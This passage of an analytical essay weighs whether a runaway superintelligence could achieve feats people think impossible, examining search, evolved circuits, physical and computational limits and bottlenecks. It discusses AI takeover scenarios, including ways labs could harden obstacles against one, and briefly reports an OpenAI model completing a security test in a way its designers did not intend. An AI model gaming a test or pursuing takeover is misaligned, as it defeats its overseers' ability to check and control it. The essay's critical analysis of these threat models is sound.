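The supplement to the book similarly says that a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess many inventions of the following century. But *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page of that supplement, adds that scientists have sometimes foreseen an invention decades ahead by calculating what physics allows. In 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the world's books could be stored in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide, using a hundred atoms per bit. He knew this was a safe estimate because DNA uses only about fifty atoms per bit. Judging by the supplement's figures, a modern memory card still stores several thousand times less in the same volume. A feat can therefore be known to be physically possible and still remain impossible in practice for a lifetime.

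The same page explains how a search can miss good designs for hundreds of millions of years. A nerve from the giraffe's brain to its throat runs down the neck, loops around the aorta and comes back up, a trip of about fifteen feet. An engineer would simply draw a shorter nerve, but evolution would need several genetic changes at once, each useless without the others. Natural selection is very bad at making such combined changes. If a design needs five genes and one animal in ten carries each of them, only one animal in 100,000 has all five.

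Yudkowsky and Soares expect machines to find designs that human engineers miss, as engineers found designs that natural selection missed. The giraffe example supports this only moderately. We know what natural selection missed because people have found it, and we can explain why natural selection couldn't reach it. Nobody can similarly explain which designs human engineers can't reach, as opposed to those they haven't got round to.

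In a passage quoted in *Book Review*, an online essay about the book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an intelligence explosion would eventually run into physical limits. They compare it to a supernova, which never becomes infinitely hot but does become hot enough to vaporise nearby planets. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, in the supplement, adds that it doesn't matter how close the machine's technology comes to those limits. The danger they describe requires only things that people have overlooked or not yet managed to build.

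### A thousand judgements

The chance that the list contains a mistake depends on the grounds for its entries. Suppose people have made 1,000 judgements that something is impossible, each judgement is 99.5 per cent reliable, and the errors are independent. The chance that all of them are right is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.7 per cent, so the chance that at least one is wrong is about 99.3 per cent. The expected number of errors is five. The 99.5 per cent figure is invented for the example, and the real error rate of experts is a historical question.

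Now suppose that all 1,000 judgements rest on the same five physical laws, each 99.99 per cent certain, and can be wrong only if one of those laws is wrong. The chance that any judgement is wrong falls to about 0.05 per cent. Adding to the list no longer helps the searcher, because ten thousand more designs for machines that create energy from nothing would all fail for the same reason.

| What the 1,000 judgements rest on | Certainty of each | Chance of at least one error |
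|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate grounds | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| 20 shared assumptions | 99.5% | 9.5% |
| 5 shared laws | 99.5% | 2.5% |
| 5 shared laws | 99.99% | 0.05% |

An error is about forty times less likely when the impossibilities share five grounds than when they rest on a thousand separate ones, and about fifty times less likely again because physical laws are more certain. The argument from search therefore works for presumed impossibilities, which rest on many separate and fallible grounds, but fails for physical impossibilities, which rest on a few laws that physicists have tested in many different ways.

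However, a judgement that cites a law can still belong with the presumed impossibilities. Anyone who claims that thermodynamics forbids some engine relies on both thermodynamics and their own reasoning about the engine. If such reasoning goes wrong independently in one case out of 200, 1,000 of these claims contain about five errors, even if thermodynamics is true. A searcher would do better to look for those errors than for an exception to the law.

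The figure of 99.3 per cent is also only the chance that the list contains at least one mistake. The machine may have no use for the feat that people misjudged, or the feat may be possible but require far too many resources. If one mistake in ten is useful, the chance that the list contains a useful one is 39 per cent. For any single feat that somebody names in advance, the chance that people have misjudged it is still only 0.5 per cent. The argument therefore supports the claim that the machine will do something people thought impossible much better than it supports a claim that the machine will do a particular feat.

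### Circuits that nobody designed

In some experiments, artificial evolution has found solutions that people had overlooked. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described the best known case in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996). He used a chip whose connections a computer can rewrite, and confined the search to a corner of 100 cells. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone. The cells react in billionths of a second, far too quickly to time such slow signals in any obvious way, so an engineer would normally supply a clock, but Thompson did not. He started with 50 random configurations, loaded each one onto the real chip, scored its output, and bred the next generation from the better ones with random changes.

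After several thousand generations, Thompson had a circuit that did the job using only about a third of the cells. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them fixed. He suspected that they influenced the others through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, effects that designers of digital circuits work hard to suppress. The circuit also performed worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip, so the search had apparently exploited peculiarities of that piece of silicon.

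Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported an even stranger result in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002). They had an evolutionary search rewire a board of transistors to find an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave of its own. Some of the winning circuits did not oscillate but worked as radio receivers, using the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers and passing them on as output. This is also a clear case of Goodhart's law. The scoring measured whether a wave came out, which had been a good sign of an oscillator until a search began to optimise for it.

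Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic and many colleagues collected dozens of such stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one, researchers were using a simulation to find ways for a six-legged robot to walk, and sorted the results by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed it was impossible to walk with no foot contact at all, but the search found a way for the robot to turn over and walk on its elbows. The researchers were right that a robot cannot walk with nothing touching the ground, but their categories counted only contact by the feet.

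The robot, the radio and Thompson's circuit all used known physics in unexpected ways. Any physicist could have explained that circuit boards pick up radio waves. Only some of the simulated creatures in the collection broke a law of nature. In one project, they swam at absurd speeds because their twitching produced rounding errors that gave them free energy. A real copy of such a creature would have gone nowhere, because the errors existed only in the program.

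These cases are good but limited evidence for the argument from search. The searches were extremely weak compared with a runaway intelligence's, and had no understanding of electronics or anything else, yet they exceeded their designers' expectations. A stronger search should find more. But Lehman and his colleagues collected surprises, and nobody collected the far more numerous runs that produced nothing of interest, so we can't tell from these cases how often such surprises occur. Thompson's search also depended on about a quarter of a million trials on a physical chip, and a machine can run trials quickly on a chip but not on a power station. Yudkowsky himself wrote that such methods can design interesting radio antennas, but that anyone who expects one to produce something like a spider will be "vastly disappointed".

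AI systems have since found broadly similar unplanned solutions. For example, AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes an OpenAI model that completed a security test in a way its designers had not intended.

### Could anything count against it?

When a critic says that some feat looks impossible, a defender can always reply that a smarter machine would think of something. It's hard to imagine an observation that would refute this reply, and the defender has named no capability that anyone could check. Yudkowsky raised the problem himself in 2013. An argument that nobody can defeat, he wrote, "is insensitive to reality", since people would find it just as persuasive in a world where nothing useful remained to be discovered. He admitted that he didn't know how we would discover that we lived in such a world. He answered that his case for an intelligence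 explosion should stand without unknown unknowns, and that he had chosen policy proposals that didn't depend much on the question. This protects his other conclusions, but it doesn't solve the problem with the argument from unknown unknowns. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who criticised the later book, remarked that a reader would expect a book with such a title to be full of evidence.

The usual reply comes from chess. AI Frontiers gives the book's version, in which we can be sure that the chess program Stockfish will beat any human although we can't say which moves it will play. Arbital explains that we can't predict the moves because anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue could play at least as well as Deep Blue. It would therefore be unreasonable to demand that defenders of the argument describe the machine's methods, since any methods they could describe would not be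 beyond human invention.

The reply shows that a prediction can be well founded and testable without naming a method. "Stockfish will win" would be refuted if Stockfish lost. But our confidence in it comes from a huge number of games against human players, and no superintelligence has a record. The prediction also assumes a position that can be won. Stockfish cannot checkmate a beginner with only a king, and a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. The comparison with chess therefore supports the claim that a superintelligence would beat people at tasks that can be done, but it can't show that a given task can be done, which is the point in dispute when people call something impossible.

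People can also prepare before an AI attempts a takeover. Kraus points out that in the book's takeover story the machine gets past one obstacle after another, and that AI companies and biological laboratories could strengthen several of those obstacles. He concludes that the danger is serious but that Yudkowsky and Soares have not proved their case.

A more basic disagreement is about how much there is to find. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses paperclip manufacturing as its example. It predicts that a superintelligence would mostly repeat existing advice, such as investing in good equipment and building factories near sources of energy and materials, and would do better by being "smarter, faster, and more efficient". This is plausible for paperclips, which people have long understood how to make, but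 less plausible for a field as poorly understood as electricity was around 1825. Yudkowsky's 2015 article makes a similar distinction between domains. A novice cannot predict a strong chess program's moves, but can be quite sure that it will not knock the board over.

To test the argument, engineers could list in advance a hundred things they believe a given circuit, program or simulated robot cannot do, record their confidence in each, and then run increasingly strong searches for ways to do them. It would favour the argument if each tenfold increase in search kept proving more entries wrong, and count against it, at least for systems of that kind, if the searches overturned only the first few. Such a test would not settle what a superintelligence could find in the world at large, but it would replace some of the anecdotes with a measured rate at which such beliefs turn out to be wrong.

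## Limits set by physics and mathematics

The argument from search works against presumed impossibilities and fails against well-tested laws, so a good deal depends on what the laws exclude. The contributors to the 1998 debate disagreed about this. Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's essay and that thirteen did. (He also asked Good and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, but neither contributed.)

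Yudkowsky made the boldest claim in his comment. He wrote that our expectations about the world rest on evolution, "the macroscopic laws of physics" and game theory among mortals, and that "none of these principles survive." In his view, our physics would disappear, along with our bodies and our society.

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky explained that he objected to macroscopic physics because it is wasteful. A basketball in flight ties up septillions of particles that could be computing, only to trace a simple curve. A superintelligence would take the ball apart, simulate it, and have "an octillion teraflops" of computing power left over. Balls would stop flying because none would be left, and gravity would work as before. The literal reading, that a runaway intelligence would do physically impossible things, is therefore not what he meant. He even remarked in passing that objects must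 travel slower than light.

Elsewhere in the essay he did go beyond known physics, giving a moderate probability to superintelligences escaping from our universe. He also rated a basic upper limit on intelligence "not plausible", partly because people like him had thought of dozens of things to do with lots of computing power. Having good uses for more computing power doesn't show that the supply is unlimited.

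### Limits known before the technology

Nielsen argued in the same debate that we can often learn what a future technology cannot do without knowing how it will work. His first example was signalling faster than light. In special relativity, observers who move differently can disagree about which of two distant events came first, unless light could have travelled from one to the other. Some observers would therefore see a faster-than-light signal arrive before it left, and a relay on a fast enough ship could return an answer before the question was sent. Nielsen concluded that such signals are very likely impossible, for an AI as well as for humans.

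His second example was a theorem from 1982, when two groups of researchers showed that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof is short. Suppose a machine turns the state |0⟩ into two copies, |00⟩, and the state |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, so when the machine receives a superposition *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩, it acts on each part separately and produces

*a*|00⟩ + *b*|11⟩.

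Two real copies of the superposition would be

*a*²|00⟩ + *ab*|01⟩ + *ab*|10⟩ + *b*²|11⟩.

These agree only if *a* or *b* is zero, so the machine fails on every true superposition.

Physicists had known everything this proof needs since the 1920s, but for half a century an engineer could have proposed a quantum copier without contradicting any known limit. We probably haven't found all the limits that follow from the laws we already have, and some feats that now look merely difficult may turn out to be impossible.

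The third example, from computer science, is a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. A computer can easily find the output of a logic circuit from its diagram by working through the gates one by one. In Succinct Circuit Value, the computer receives only a short description from which it could generate the diagram, and the circuit may have exponentially more gates than the description has symbols. Nielsen overstated the result slightly when he wrote that researchers had proved this problem intractable even for quantum computers. The proof covers only ordinary computers that don't use randomness. In 1998, theorists expected the same to be true of quantum computers but had not proved it.

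Vinge once suggested that after the Singularity, people might be able to attain any goal they could state and objectively measure. In his reply to the comments, he conceded that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that are unattainable. Those examples refute the literal claim that a runaway intelligence could do anything. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, in a comment that Nielsen (1998) reposted to the Extropians list in *Singularity*, said that those who pass through the Singularity will still have to fight the tough laws of the universe and won't fly faster than light. In his reply to Benford, Vinge kept a weaker version of the claim, writing that some barriers we regard as immutable may be misconceptions.

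Nielsen also criticised what he called the *defeatist hypothesis*, that new technology will make possible everything physics allows, so making predictions is pointless. He thought this far too pessimistic. Even if the premise were true, we would still have to predict what physics allows. Drexler accepted something close to the premise but drew the opposite conclusion. His first law, in Edge's *Drexler's Law*, is that "Physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law." If that is right, the limits are the best available guide to the long run, although we can't tell from them how long it will take to reach them.

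Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation that would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The prediction is bold but consistent with relativity. The disc of our galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so a galactic empire would take tens of thousands of years to establish, however quickly the research was done. It therefore could not arrive soon after a superintelligence, unlike other things that the science-fiction writers Vinge described had placed millions of years ahead.

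### Exploratory engineering

Drexler called his own method *exploratory engineering*. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler*, he describes it as the study of "the timeless implications of known physical law", and gives the Russian rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky as an example. In 1903 Tsiolkovsky published the equation

final speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel / mass without fuel).

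Getting into orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air. Burning hydrogen with oxygen produces exhaust at about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket must weigh about eight and a half times as much full as empty. That ratio is demanding, but tanks and engines can be made light enough to meet it. Tsiolkovsky could therefore know that spaceflight was possible, half a century before anyone had the tools for it.

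The method is to choose a design simple enough to calculate, rely only on well-tested laws, and take the unfavourable value wherever a number is uncertain. If the design still works, something at least as good is possible. Feynman's estimate of how small a library could be had the same structure. *Theoretical Applied Science*, an essay on nanotechnology, describes the aim as finding out what people can possibly build and what they can't. Showing that something can be built is much easier, because one workable design is enough. One failed design doesn't rule out the others, so proving that nobody can build something requires a law or theorem that covers every design.

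Drexler applied the method to machines that would assemble products atom by atom. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* reports that models of such machines violate no existing physical law, and compares them to relay computers. Inventors knew about relays in the 1820s and about programmable machines soon afterwards, but nobody built a relay computer until much later. A critic of Drexler agrees, in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, that the proposals "do not obviously break physical laws", but sees serious difficulties in them. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether and how anyone could build the machines, which is a question of practical or presumed impossibility.

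### What computing costs

A runaway intelligence has to compute, and physics limits computing in several ways. The first is Landauer's limit, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1 and a computer resets it to 0. The cell no longer shows which value it held, but the basic laws of physics do not let two different pasts lead to exactly the same present, so the lost information must go into the surroundings as disorder. This raises their entropy by at least *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and at temperature *T* it releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. At room temperature, that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

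Yudkowsky's basketball-sized computer would run at an octillion teraflops, or 10³⁹ operations per second. If each operation erases about ten bits, the computer would need at least 3 × 10¹⁹ watts at room temperature, roughly 200 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and it would vaporise at once.

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A *reversible* computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so in principle it can use less energy per step, but it needs extra memory and must run slowly to waste little energy. Open Philanthropy lists the capabilities Drexler claimed for molecular machines, including logic gates that dissipate less than 10⁻²¹ joules. That is under half the energy needed to erase a single bit, so such gates could only work if they mostly avoided erasing anything. The listed claim for whole computers is much more modest. They would perform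 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt, which allows each instruction the energy of about 35,000 erasures.

A second limit also applies to reversible computers. To compute, a physical system has to change from one state to another that is clearly distinguishable, and in quantum mechanics a system with average energy *E* needs at least *h*/4*E* of time to do so, where *h* is Planck's constant. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd used this limit to describe the ultimate computer. Converting a kilogram of matter entirely into energy gives *E* = *mc*² = 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 4*E*/*h*, or about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰, operations per second. Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) cites this figure and adds that the matter would mostly resemble a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang.

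The sun's entire output, used for ordinary, irreversible arithmetic at room temperature, would support about 10⁴⁶ operations per second. Lloyd's limit for a one-kilogram computer is nearly 50,000 times higher. He proved that no kilogram can do more, but nobody has suggested how to build a computer that comes anywhere near that limit.

Sandberg also gives a limit for machines made of ordinary matter, which start to break up above about 10¹⁵ changes of state per second because the energy involved exceeds that of chemical bonds. He estimates that current computers switch about 100,000 times more slowly.

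### A month for an answer from the Moon

The speed of light particularly constrains fast minds. For a mind running a million times faster than a human one, a subjective second lasts a microsecond, in which light travels only 300 metres. A message between two such minds on opposite sides of the Earth would take about 18 subjective hours to arrive, so they could not converse in real time. A reply from the Moon would take a subjective month. Better engineering can hardly help, because signals in optical fibre already travel at about 70 per cent of the speed of light, as Sandberg notes.

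A computer the size of a brain could still run a million times faster than a brain and keep its parts synchronized, because light travels three million times faster than signals in the fastest human nerve fibres, which move at about 100 metres per second. To run a billion times faster, the computer would have to be much smaller. Each tenfold increase in speed cuts the distance light covers in one step to a tenth, so signals can reach only a thousandth of the volume in that step.

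This weakens part of the argument from speed. Solomonoff assumed his machines would share everything in full detail, and machines in one building could do so. Machines spread around the planet would wait longer for each other's messages, in subjective time, than human colleagues wait for each other's replies by telephone. They could still work separately and exchange results, as scientists did for centuries, but the speed-up would make the community less closely connected.

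Sandberg mentions two further problems for fast minds. Large devices respond slowly to commands, and sensors collect less data per subjective second. If a camera receives a million photons a second, a mind running a million times faster gets one photon per subjective second. To see as well as we do, it would need far brighter light or far larger lenses.

### How much room is left

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (March 2025) tries to estimate how far present AI is from the limits. Forethought, a research organisation, published it as a rough research note and warned that it was less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. The note measures the room left in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it.

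Forethought estimates how much software could improve by comparing AI training with human learning. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, assuming the brain performs 10¹⁵ a second for thirty years. Forethought guessed that GPT-6, then a future OpenAI model, would take 10²⁹ operations to train, by assuming that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would match the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of those operations is as useful as one in the brain, software has at least five orders of magnitude to gain. Human learning isn't optimal either, since people spend little of their lives studying and their brains evolved through a blind process. Forethought uses Davidson and Houlden's estimate that this adds another four to ten orders of magnitude, which makes the total nine to fifteen, with a midpoint of twelve.

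The first five orders of magnitude depend on the guess that training a model of that ability takes 10²⁹ operations. If it takes a tenth as many, the five orders become four, and each further factor of ten removes another. The figure for the brain is just as uncertain. If a brain performs 10¹³ useful operations a second rather than 10¹⁵, software could improve by two more orders of magnitude.

The note measures chip efficiency in operations per joule and puts the best current figure at about 10¹³. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and keeping one 8-bit result erases about eight bits, which Forethought rounds up to ten to cover the steps in between. Landauer's limit then allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above the current figure. This is the firmest part of the calculation because it starts from a law of physics. The research group Epoch, whose estimate the note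 uses, expects the present kind of chip to become only about 200 times more efficient. If chips have become twice as efficient since March 2025, the remaining room has shrunk by only 0.3 orders of magnitude.

The last source of growth is making more chips and powering them. Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity and could perhaps use a hundred times that share. Solar power on Earth could multiply the energy supply by about 3,000, which would require collecting about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet, including the oceans. Like Lloyd's computer, that figure is a limit rather than a forecast. The larger share and the larger supply together give roughly five orders of magnitude, and capturing all of the sun's output would add nine more.

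Adding these up, Forethought gets about 12 orders of magnitude from better software alone, 18 if chips also improve, and 23 with more chips on Earth or 32 with the whole output of the sun. Software is the largest single contribution for a runaway that stays on Earth, and its estimate is based least on physics. No law sets a minimum number of operations for learning or guarantees that 10¹⁵ would be enough.

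Sandberg reached an even larger number by fitting S-shaped curves to the history of computing power per dollar. The median fit left room for about 20 more orders of magnitude of improvement. But past prices contain no information about Landauer's limit. Electricity costs money, so ordinary computing cannot become 20 orders of magnitude cheaper unless energy becomes almost free.

The claim that physics leaves a lot of room above human ability does not depend on any of the doubtful figures. A brain runs on about 20 watts. At Landauer's limit, 20 watts would support 6 × 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 600,000 brains if a brain performs 10¹⁵. If a brain performs a hundred times more, the same power would still support the equivalent of 6,000 brains, as many as in a large research institute. Chalmers was probably right that human brains are far below the physical cap.

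### The ceiling and the date

A ceiling on computing limits how far the doubling series in the argument from speed can go, without delaying it much. Machines would reach Landauer's limit after an improvement of 6.5 orders of magnitude, or about 22 doublings. In Yudkowsky's four-year series, this would happen about 30 seconds (4/2²² of a year) before the moment at which the formula gives infinite speed.

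A much lower ceiling would change the date very little. If chips could improve only by Epoch's factor of 200, the series would stop a week before the four years were up. But the machines would end up 200 times faster instead of three million, which would greatly affect what they could do.

This calculation treats more operations per joule as more speed, but a more efficient chip may run more copies of a mind without running any of them faster. Sandberg's limit on switching in ordinary matter does apply to speed. Its five orders of magnitude amount to about 17 doublings, so the series would reach that limit some twenty minutes before the end.

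If each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, 22 doublings take 44 years, so growth no longer hits the ceiling abruptly after a short time. Returns to research might fall long before the machines come near the limits, and whether they do is a separate question that matters more to the date than the limits do. Physics rules out infinite computing power, which Yudkowsky forecast in 1996. That objection does not apply to the forecast by Vinge, who wrote in 1998 that he had never claimed anything would become infinite.

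### Chaos

Chaos limits foresight because small differences in a chaotic system grow exponentially. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and the forecast is useless once they have grown a thousandfold, it will be useful for about 20 days. Instruments a million times more precise would add only 40 days, the time it takes errors to double another 20 times. In the real atmosphere the gain would be smaller, because errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms.

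Extra intelligence doesn't remove this limit. A superintelligence with a perfect theory of the atmosphere would still need to know the current state of the air, and each extra day of forecasting multiplies the precision it needs. The same is true of any long plan in which small errors grow with each step. The popular idea that a machine could predict its opponents' every move for years is therefore implausible, unless people are much less chaotic than the weather.

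*Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, an online note, describes a related limit that the physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed. For many systems, the only way to predict the future state is to simulate every step. A fast machine can still predict such a system in time if it knows the starting state and can simulate the system faster than it runs in reality. Chaos is more restrictive because no amount of computing can supply measurements that nobody has made.

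A planner can also control a system without predicting it. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a remark that the physicist Freeman Dyson attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on a fingertip will fall, but anyone with a little practice can keep it upright by watching it and moving their hand. Instability even helps, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect. This method requires sensors and actuators close to the system that respond faster than the errors grow. Chaos therefore limits a machine that has to commit to a long plan much more than one that can keep adjusting.

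### Hard problems

Computational complexity theory studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size. The writer Ramez Naam used it to argue against a rapid intelligence explosion. He pointed out that chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard because the work grows so steeply with the size of the molecule. He expected designing better minds to be the same sort of problem.

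Forethought's estimates show how severe this can be. Chips near Landauer's limit would provide about 10⁶ times more computing. Adding the energy available on Earth makes it 10¹¹ times, and adding the whole output of the sun makes it 10²⁰. The gain in the size of problem that the machines could solve in the same time would be:

| Work for a problem of size *N* | 10⁶ times the computing | 10¹¹ times | 10²⁰ times |
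|---|---|---|---|
| *N*² | 1,000 times larger | 316,000 times larger | 10 billion times larger |
| *N*³ | 100 times larger | 4,600 times larger | 4.6 million times larger |
| *N*⁷ | 7 times larger | 37 times larger | 720 times larger |
| 2 to the power of *N* | 20 items more | 37 items more | 66 items more |

If a problem with *N* items really takes 2 to the power of *N* steps, a civilisation that harnesses its entire star can handle 66 more items than we can. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would have performed only about 2²²⁷ operations if it had been running since the Big Bang.

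Gwern replies that the problems people care about rarely require the number of steps in the last row. One example is the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. The classic method that guarantees the best answer takes more than 2 to the power of *N* steps, so 300 cities would be hopeless. Yet researchers have found the best route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length. The theoretical limit applies to finding a perfect answer for the worst possible map. Real maps are easier, and a delivery company can accept a route that is slightly too long.

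A theorem can limit one method of doing a task without limiting others. Sorting a million items by comparing pairs takes at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, because fewer comparisons can't distinguish all the possible orders. No intelligence will ever do better by that method. But if the items are whole numbers in a known range, a computer can use each number's value to place it, without comparing it to any other item.

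A new kind of machine can move a problem from one row of the table to another. In a post to the Extropians list in July 1998, Nielsen pointed out that no classical computer that fits in our universe could simulate a quantum computer of modest size. Describing 300 quantum bits can take up to 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer might therefore solve some of Naam's chemistry problems that ordinary computers never will. Sandberg cautions that quantum computers have such an advantage only for certain problems.

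Gwern also objects to the assumption that a machine only slightly better at hard problems would have only slightly more influence. Complexity limits how well anyone can perform, but a rival needs only to perform better than we do. The difficulty of chess, for example, grows extremely fast with the size of the board, for people and programs alike. Yet by 2016 ratings, the program Komodo would have scored about 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Ignoring draws, that means winning 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

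Complexity is still relevant despite these replies. In the LessWrong discussion of *Complexity no bar to AI*, a commenter objected that complexity is a decent guide to difficulty in practice, especially when theorists consider typical cases and approximate answers. Sorting is easy and simulating quantum mechanics on an ordinary computer is hard, as the theory suggests. Gwern's argument works best against the claim that complexity makes a powerful AI impossible. It gives weaker support to the claim that an AI could perform a particular feat, because someone would have to show that the feat allows a good enough approximation or a way around the problem. Many feats do, but someone has to examine them to find out which.

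Cryptographers look for problems that are hard in nearly every case, not only in the worst one. A modern cipher may use a 256-bit key, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. If an ordinary computer ran at Landauer's limit and erased only one bit for each key it tried, the energy that the sun emits in ten billion years would be enough to try about 2²¹⁵ keys, a tiny fraction of the total. A quantum computer could find the key in about 2¹²⁸ steps, and nobody has proved that no faster method exists. But as Gwern points out, the American National Security Agency seldom needs to break a cipher to read a message. Its staff have intercepted computers in the post and fitted them with bugs, exploited faults in software, and stolen keys.

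## The case that the world would slow it down

In his comment for the 1998 debate, Max More was sure that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow almost automatically, or that it would then change everything within hours, days or a few weeks. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a superfast mind would still need money, have to run experiments and wait for the results, and have to work with people and companies that move at their own speed. More thought a few such minds would make little difference to the world. Millions of them working together would bring impressively fast improvements, but no sudden break with the past.

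More's example was the office computer. Businesses had used computers for decades, but he thought productivity gains had begun to show only in the previous few years, as companies reorganised their work around the machines. The comparison is imperfect because human managers had to work out how to use those computers, and a superintelligence could do much of that work itself.

Benford made a similar objection from physics. He wrote that any singularity disappears if one adds "a simple resistive term" to the equation, because nothing works perfectly. He was right that resistance prevents infinite growth, but how much it slows finite growth depends on its size. Suppose each doubling in Yudkowsky's four-year series also needs a fixed delay to build and test new chips. A millionfold speed-up then takes about four years and five months if the delay is a week, and 24 years if it is a year.

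More wrote that physical changes would take time unless advanced nanotechnology and robotics arrived before the superintelligence did. Bostrom argued in the same debate that a superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. If so, the delay More expected would end soon after the superintelligence arrived. They disagreed about how long a superintelligence would keep depending on slow people and factories.

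### A jump or a faster climb

Hanson's objection came from economics. A single sudden gain in how fast machines think makes some kinds of production cheaper, so world output jumps once and then grows at its old rate. For example, if the world economy grows by 3 per cent a year and faster machines double its output, the world gets about 23 years ahead of schedule and then goes on growing by 3 per cent a year.

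This is correct for one gain, but an intelligence explosion is supposed to be a long series of gains, and jumps that keep coming amount to a higher growth rate. So Hanson also needed his other argument, that each improvement is harder than the last because people make the easy ones first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so later years of schooling add less. Factory workers improve with practice, but more and more slowly. Average IQ scores rose through the twentieth century without accelerating. Computers made engineers more capable without speeding up Moore's law because, as Hanson wrote, "while engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder."

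These examples make it plausible that improvement gets harder, but measurements of *r*, the returns to research, are a better test of whether it gets harder fast enough to prevent a runaway.

Hanson also conceded that he expected spurts of growth once "human" workers no longer had to reproduce at a biological rate. Raising and training an engineer takes more than twenty years, while copying a program takes minutes.

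In the September discussion on the Extropians list, Finney suggested that laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them. He called the result "social shear", with some people pushing ahead while others held back. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than people could carry out, and that the rate at which people could absorb change had long limited economic growth (Finney and colleagues). If he was right, a superintelligence would achieve little by merely adding more ideas. It would have to produce better ideas than those already waiting, or find ways to carry them out faster.

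### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

A bottleneck is a step that does not speed up when the thinking does. Suppose a share *s* of a project's time goes on such steps, and the rest is thinking that becomes *n* times faster. The whole project then becomes

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it for programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. However large *n* gets, the speed-up never exceeds 1/*s*.

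| Share of time that cannot speed up | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | A million times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 9.9 times | 91 times | 999 times | 1,000 times |

If a tenth of a project cannot be hurried, even infinitely fast thought would make the whole project only ten times faster. If only a hundredth cannot be hurried, the limit is a hundred times faster. Most of the benefit comes from the first increases in speed. If a tenth is fixed, a mind a hundred times faster than ours would finish almost as soon as one a million times faster.

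Vinge's million years would require a ten-thousandfold speed-up. That is possible only if less than 0.01 per cent of research time is fixed, which is less than an hour of unavoidable waiting in each year of ordinary research. Very little laboratory science meets that condition, though some mathematics may.

The formula assumes that the machine would carry out the project as people would, only thinking faster. A drug project might consist of nine years of thinking and one of waiting. If the thinking took no time, the project would still take a year. Any further speedup would have to come from shortening the wait, for example with a test that produced results in six months, and a fast mind would have plenty of time to work out how to do that.

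### "Thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gave the gradualist position its best-known label in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium. He criticised a scenario popular with believers in the Singularity. In that scenario, an AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power in a few hours, works out how to design artificial proteins in a few more, and orders some from laboratories by email. Two days later the proteins arrive by courier and assemble themselves into a machine that can build more advanced machines. Kelly imagined the AI appearing on 12 February 2045, Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and said that "not much" would happen the next day.

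He called the mistake "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Nobody could discover how the body ages by reading all the existing papers and thinking hard, because they don't contain enough of the right data. Getting more data requires experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer could simulate a cell very fast, but someone would still have to check the simulation against real cells, which live at their usual pace.

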